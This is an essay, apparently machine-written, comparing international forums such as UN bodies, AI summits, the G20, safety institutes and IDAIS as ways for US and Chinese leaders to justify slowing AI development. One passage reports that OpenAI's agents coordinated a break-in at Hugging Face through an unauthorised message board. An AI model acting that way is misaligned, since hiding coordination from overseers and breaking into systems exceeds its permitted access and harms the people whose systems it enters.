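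### The UN's scientists and Guterres's deadline

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies to deal with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, including Americans and Chinese, who do not speak for their governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it along with other UN meetings held that September.

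When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. The United States said the UN was overreaching, but the Assembly had told the panel only to review existing research on civilian AI and to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can therefore report that a kind of AI system is dangerous, but it cannot tell anyone to stop building it.

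The panel's most relevant work so far is a brief on AI agents, published as the General Assembly opened in September 2026. It describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Either government could cite this account without relying on the other's intelligence services. But the brief appeared about two months after the attack. The panel also has no right to inspect laboratories, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators disclose.

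António Guterres wants to build on both bodies. On 23 November, at the end of a special summit in Barbados on AI safety, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

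The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

These proposals are far less specific than U Thant's first appeal in 1962, in which he told two leaders exactly what to suspend. Guterres asked nearly two hundred governments to begin writing rules. The Barbados summit's declaration mostly called for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity.

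Guterres was also near the end of his term (Dominican Republic Post, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026), so his successor will have to do most of the work to meet the deadline. A new secretary-general might have a better chance with Washington, which can veto candidates for the post. He or she could send Trump and Xi identical requests for a short pause without putting it to a vote.

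Xi would probably find a UN request easy to accept in principle. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council in 2025, its vice foreign minister called for a consensus on global AI governance (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). But much of China's work at the UN aims to spread AI. In May 2026, its UN ambassador spoke to a group of countries seeking more help to build AI capacity, and tied the technology to the UN's development goals (Fu, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). A limit on the largest training runs would fit that programme only if poorer countries did not see it as a limit on them.

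### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported a scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio led.

The summits came closest to restraint in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it, so the promise has the same weakness as OpenAI's charter.

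In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States disliked the emphasis on safety and refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain did not sign either, but it complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

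A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China were among more than eighty countries that endorsed a declaration containing only voluntary steps. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. So the Trump administration will sign a summit text if it commits the administration to nothing. A president looking for cover would need a summit that returns to the subject of Bletchley and produces an actual request.

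French President Emmanuel Macron tried a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

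The Paris Call cannot help Trump or Xi much, since neither the United States nor China has joined it. It might help companies, though. Altman could defend an outside test to his investors by pointing out that his main rival, Anthropic, had accepted the same commitment, although Google had not. The United States could also join later. The first Trump administration declined to sign a similar appeal on cybersecurity that Macron launched in 2018, but the Biden administration joined it in 2021.

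### The G20

The G20 brings together the leaders of the largest economies every year, including the American and Chinese presidents. It has the advantage that Trump has already endorsed an AI text there. In Osaka in 2019, he and the other leaders welcomed a set of principles for safe, transparent and accountable AI, though these did not commit anyone to slow down.

In 2025 Trump boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg because of a quarrel with South Africa, the host. The United States is hosting the 2026 meeting in Miami and is more interested in growth than in restraint. Britain takes over in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to discussions. He wants a single set of global standards.

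This makes 2027 a more promising year than 2026. The G20 cannot test models, and it works by consensus, but an American president can follow its decisions without seeming to take orders from the UN. Leaders also meet privately at such summits. The Asia-Pacific meeting in Shenzhen served the same purpose in November. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi urged the region's economies to coordinate more on AI, and that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline.

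### Groups that one side built

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, including Pakistan. It offers developing countries a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. It has no visible record on restraint yet, and its members may not want restraint. An American president could not justify slowing AI to Congress by citing a request from a body led by Beijing.

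If Xi wanted to limit Chinese training runs, a request from 29 friendly governments could still help him do so without seeming to yield to Washington.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a partnership of free-market economies that is even less interested in limits. At its June 2026 summit, the State Department's Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). But because the administration created Pax Silica, the administration's supporters would find it hard to call the group a globalist scheme. If a future president wanted to slow AI down, allies in the group could ask for a slowdown.

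Two leaders could therefore use different groups for the same deal. If Washington and Beijing privately agreed on a 30-day pause in large training runs, Pax Silica could ask the American president for it and the Chinese-led organisation could ask Xi. Each leader would then be accepting a request from his own partners. The two governments did something similar in September, when they published separate texts for one agreement.

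A third group is the network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. China isn't a member, though it set up its own counterpart in 2025. The members have run joint tests to make their results comparable. In December 2025, they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name.

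The institutes are the only official bodies on the list that can examine a model themselves. But Chinese officials have reason to doubt the American one. In September 2025, the American institute published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable than American models and easier to hijack. The commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but Chinese officials would struggle to accept a finding from the same institute that a Chinese model was too dangerous to release.

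### Unofficial talks

The best-known unofficial dialogue on AI between Chinese and Western experts is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its leading members include Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, or things no AI system should be able to do, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval.

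A ban on AI systems improving themselves would slow development a great deal, because the leading companies already use AI for much of their research. IDAIS has therefore gone further towards restraint than any of the official forums. Scientists who don't answer to voters or shareholders can do this more easily, and what they sign does not bind any government.

The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met unofficially from 1957, offer a more encouraging precedent. In 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed automatic stations to listen for underground nuclear tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. It did not settle the dispute over inspections that kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. Scientists can give a leader an idea to present as his own, but they may have little standing with his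 voters, since few people have heard of them.

### How the forums compare

The trust entries in this table are rough judgements. The American ones refer mainly to Trump's supporters, because a Democratic president would answer to people who tend to think better of the UN.

| Forum | Are both countries in it? | Do home audiences trust it? | Can it meet privately? | Can it certify facts? | How fast can it act? | Has either leader denounced it? |
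|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Yes, with vetoes | US: little. China: yes | Yes | No | Hours, unless someone vetoes | Trump rejects UN control of AI |
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both | US: little. China: probably | Yes | Reviews evidence, no inspections | Weeks or months | US voted against its members |
| Global Dialogue | Yes | US: little. China: yes | Mostly public | No | Yearly | Trump rejects UN control of AI |
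| AI summits | Yes | US: mixed. China: yes | On the margins | Through a scientific report | About once a year | Vance attacked their safety focus |
| Paris Call | Neither | Little known | Yes | Promises some outside tests | No deadlines | No |
| China-led AI organisation | China only | US: no. China: yes | Yes | No record yet | Unclear | Not prominently |
| G20 | Yes | US: fair. China: yes | Yes | No | Yearly | US boycotted one summit |
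| Safety institutes | US only | US: fair. China: no | Yes | Yes, by testing models | Weeks | No |
| IDAIS | Scientists from both | Little known | Yes | Expert opinion only | Months | No |

No forum does well on every question. The institutes can establish facts but leave out China. The Security Council includes both the United States and China, but it cannot test a model. The G20 has the fewest obvious faults for an American president, though it would need to get its facts from elsewhere.

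### Would scientists give better cover than diplomats?

A scientific finding gives a leader new information to cite and may persuade voters that carrying on is riskier than they thought, while just a request from other governments may do neither.

The survey experiments give this idea some support. New information and expert agreement helped an American president who dropped a threat much more than a call for UN mediation helped the government in the Japanese experiment on the Senkaku Islands. The comparison is crude because the studies described different crises to people in different countries, and the Americans read that the experts agreed.

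AI experts disagree, so a leader's opponents would quote the ones who reject the finding. They would also look into the scientists behind it. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anyone who disliked a finding from his panel could say he had made up his mind before he saw the evidence. That charge would be effective in a television advert, even though it would be unfair to the panel's other 39 members.

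In the summer of 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out whether outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. On 21 August they agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land and some ships could detect most of them. The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year and negotiate a ban. He could present the offer as a response to the scientists' findings. The pause in testing began that autumn.

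Then new American underground tests suggested that small explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the United States raised this in January 1959, the Soviets suspected it was an excuse to reopen a settled question. The revised finding helped spoil talks that the original finding had helped a willing leader to start. Talks on AI would probably be more vulnerable to such revisions, because evaluators' tests can become outdated within months.

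A finding can also push leaders to speed up. In 1941 a British committee of scientists reported that an atomic bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the United States to begin a crash programme. Similarly, if the safety institutes certified that a model could break into any bank in the world, some generals would want to obtain it.

A finding that a system's builders cannot control it would therefore do the most to support restraint. A country may gain from racing to build a powerful weapon, but it mainly endangers itself if it can't control what it builds. Xi's phrase about human control already covers this kind of danger.

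Even a perfect finding that a model is dangerous cannot assure American voters that China will stop too. A technical body would therefore give better cover for a step the United States takes alone, such as delaying one release, than for a longer pause. For that, the president would need scientists to establish the danger and a political body that includes China to ask both countries to act on it.

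### Starting with two countries or with everyone

Most of the UN proposals start wide. That gives every country a voice, but it also gives many of them a chance to say no. Suppose that an agreement needs consensus, as Russia wants, and that each government independently has only a 1 percent chance of blocking it. The chance that nobody blocks it is

$$0.99^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of governments. With two governments it is 98 percent. With the G20's 21 members it is 81 percent, and with all 193 members of the UN it is only 14 percent. Real governments do not decide independently, and the United States is far more likely to object than most. But the example shows why a universal agreement tends to end up asking for very little.

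Small agreements have sometimes led to treaties. On 19 September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister told the UN that Moscow was ready to agree on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. Kennedy welcomed the idea the next day, in the same speech in which he proposed a joint flight to the moon. Within a month the General Assembly had adopted a resolution against putting such weapons in orbit, without a vote, and in 1967 it became part of a treaty. The resolution required little of either country, because neither was about to station nuclear weapons in orbit. The joint moon flight would have required much more of both, and Congress blocked it.

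The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and other countries then won some changes. The UN General Assembly endorsed the result the following June. India refused to join, partly because the treaty let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

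Pakistan's warning about the denial of technology suggests that other countries would raise the same objection to an AI deal between the two leading powers. The two powers could soften that objection by limiting only the largest training runs, which few other countries could afford anyway, and by sharing safety tools.

Starting with two governments also makes sense because leaders need less cover for the early steps than for later ones. Warning a rival about an accident is easy to defend, as the September agreement showed, so leaders need hardly any cover for it, and waiting for 193 governments to endorse it would only waste time. A cap on training is much harder to defend. By the time the two governments were ready for one, they could have agreed on what counts as an incident and compared their tests, and the G20 could endorse the cap as the next step in a process that already worked. *Before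 the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

A bilateral deal depends heavily on Trump and Xi. If they fall out over Taiwan, their AI talks may stop that week. A wider group could keep the technical work going, which is a good reason to bring others in early, even if they don't negotiate the first limits.

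### When the leading country does not want to slow down

On the morning of 24 September, before his summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that this put him at odds even with Xi. The company heads, the UN, many allies and his main rival had all offered him reasons to accept some restraint, but he rejected them.

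In the earlier notation, we would expect this if $B$, the value he places on slowing down, is below $P_0$. He would then carry on even if he could take back his words without any penalty.

In the past, too, American support for these forums probably depended mostly on which administration was in office. Under Joe Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley declaration and convened the Security Council on AI. Under Trump, it refused to sign the declaration in Paris and told the Council not to take up the subject. The Council's elected members had changed by then, but its rules and its five permanent members had not. However, the texts and the circumstances had also changed, and Biden never asked any forum to slow American companies. His officials wanted safety rules alongside continued American leadership.

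Facts also don't stop a leader who has decided to go ahead. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear inspectors, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that he had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. ElBaradei had access, expertise and the world's attention, which is more than the AI panel has.

There are two good replies to this argument. First, $B$ can change suddenly. After a serious accident, a president and the public might both be frightened enough to act, but only for days. The president would need a definition of an incident, a trusted test and a draft request to be ready by then, because the moment might pass if diplomats started writing them after the accident. Second, scientific work can itself raise $B$ if it convinces a president or his advisers that nobody knows how to control the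 next generation of systems.

Both replies favour quiet preparation over large public sessions. When a forum invites the American government to accept limits on camera, officials have to answer. In September they ruled out a pause in front of the world's foreign ministers. They might have said the same elsewhere, but if an accident later changed Trump's mind, his critics could replay those refusals. A session meant to make slowing down easier may therefore have made it a little harder. When scientists compare tests in private, Trump does not have to refuse anything.
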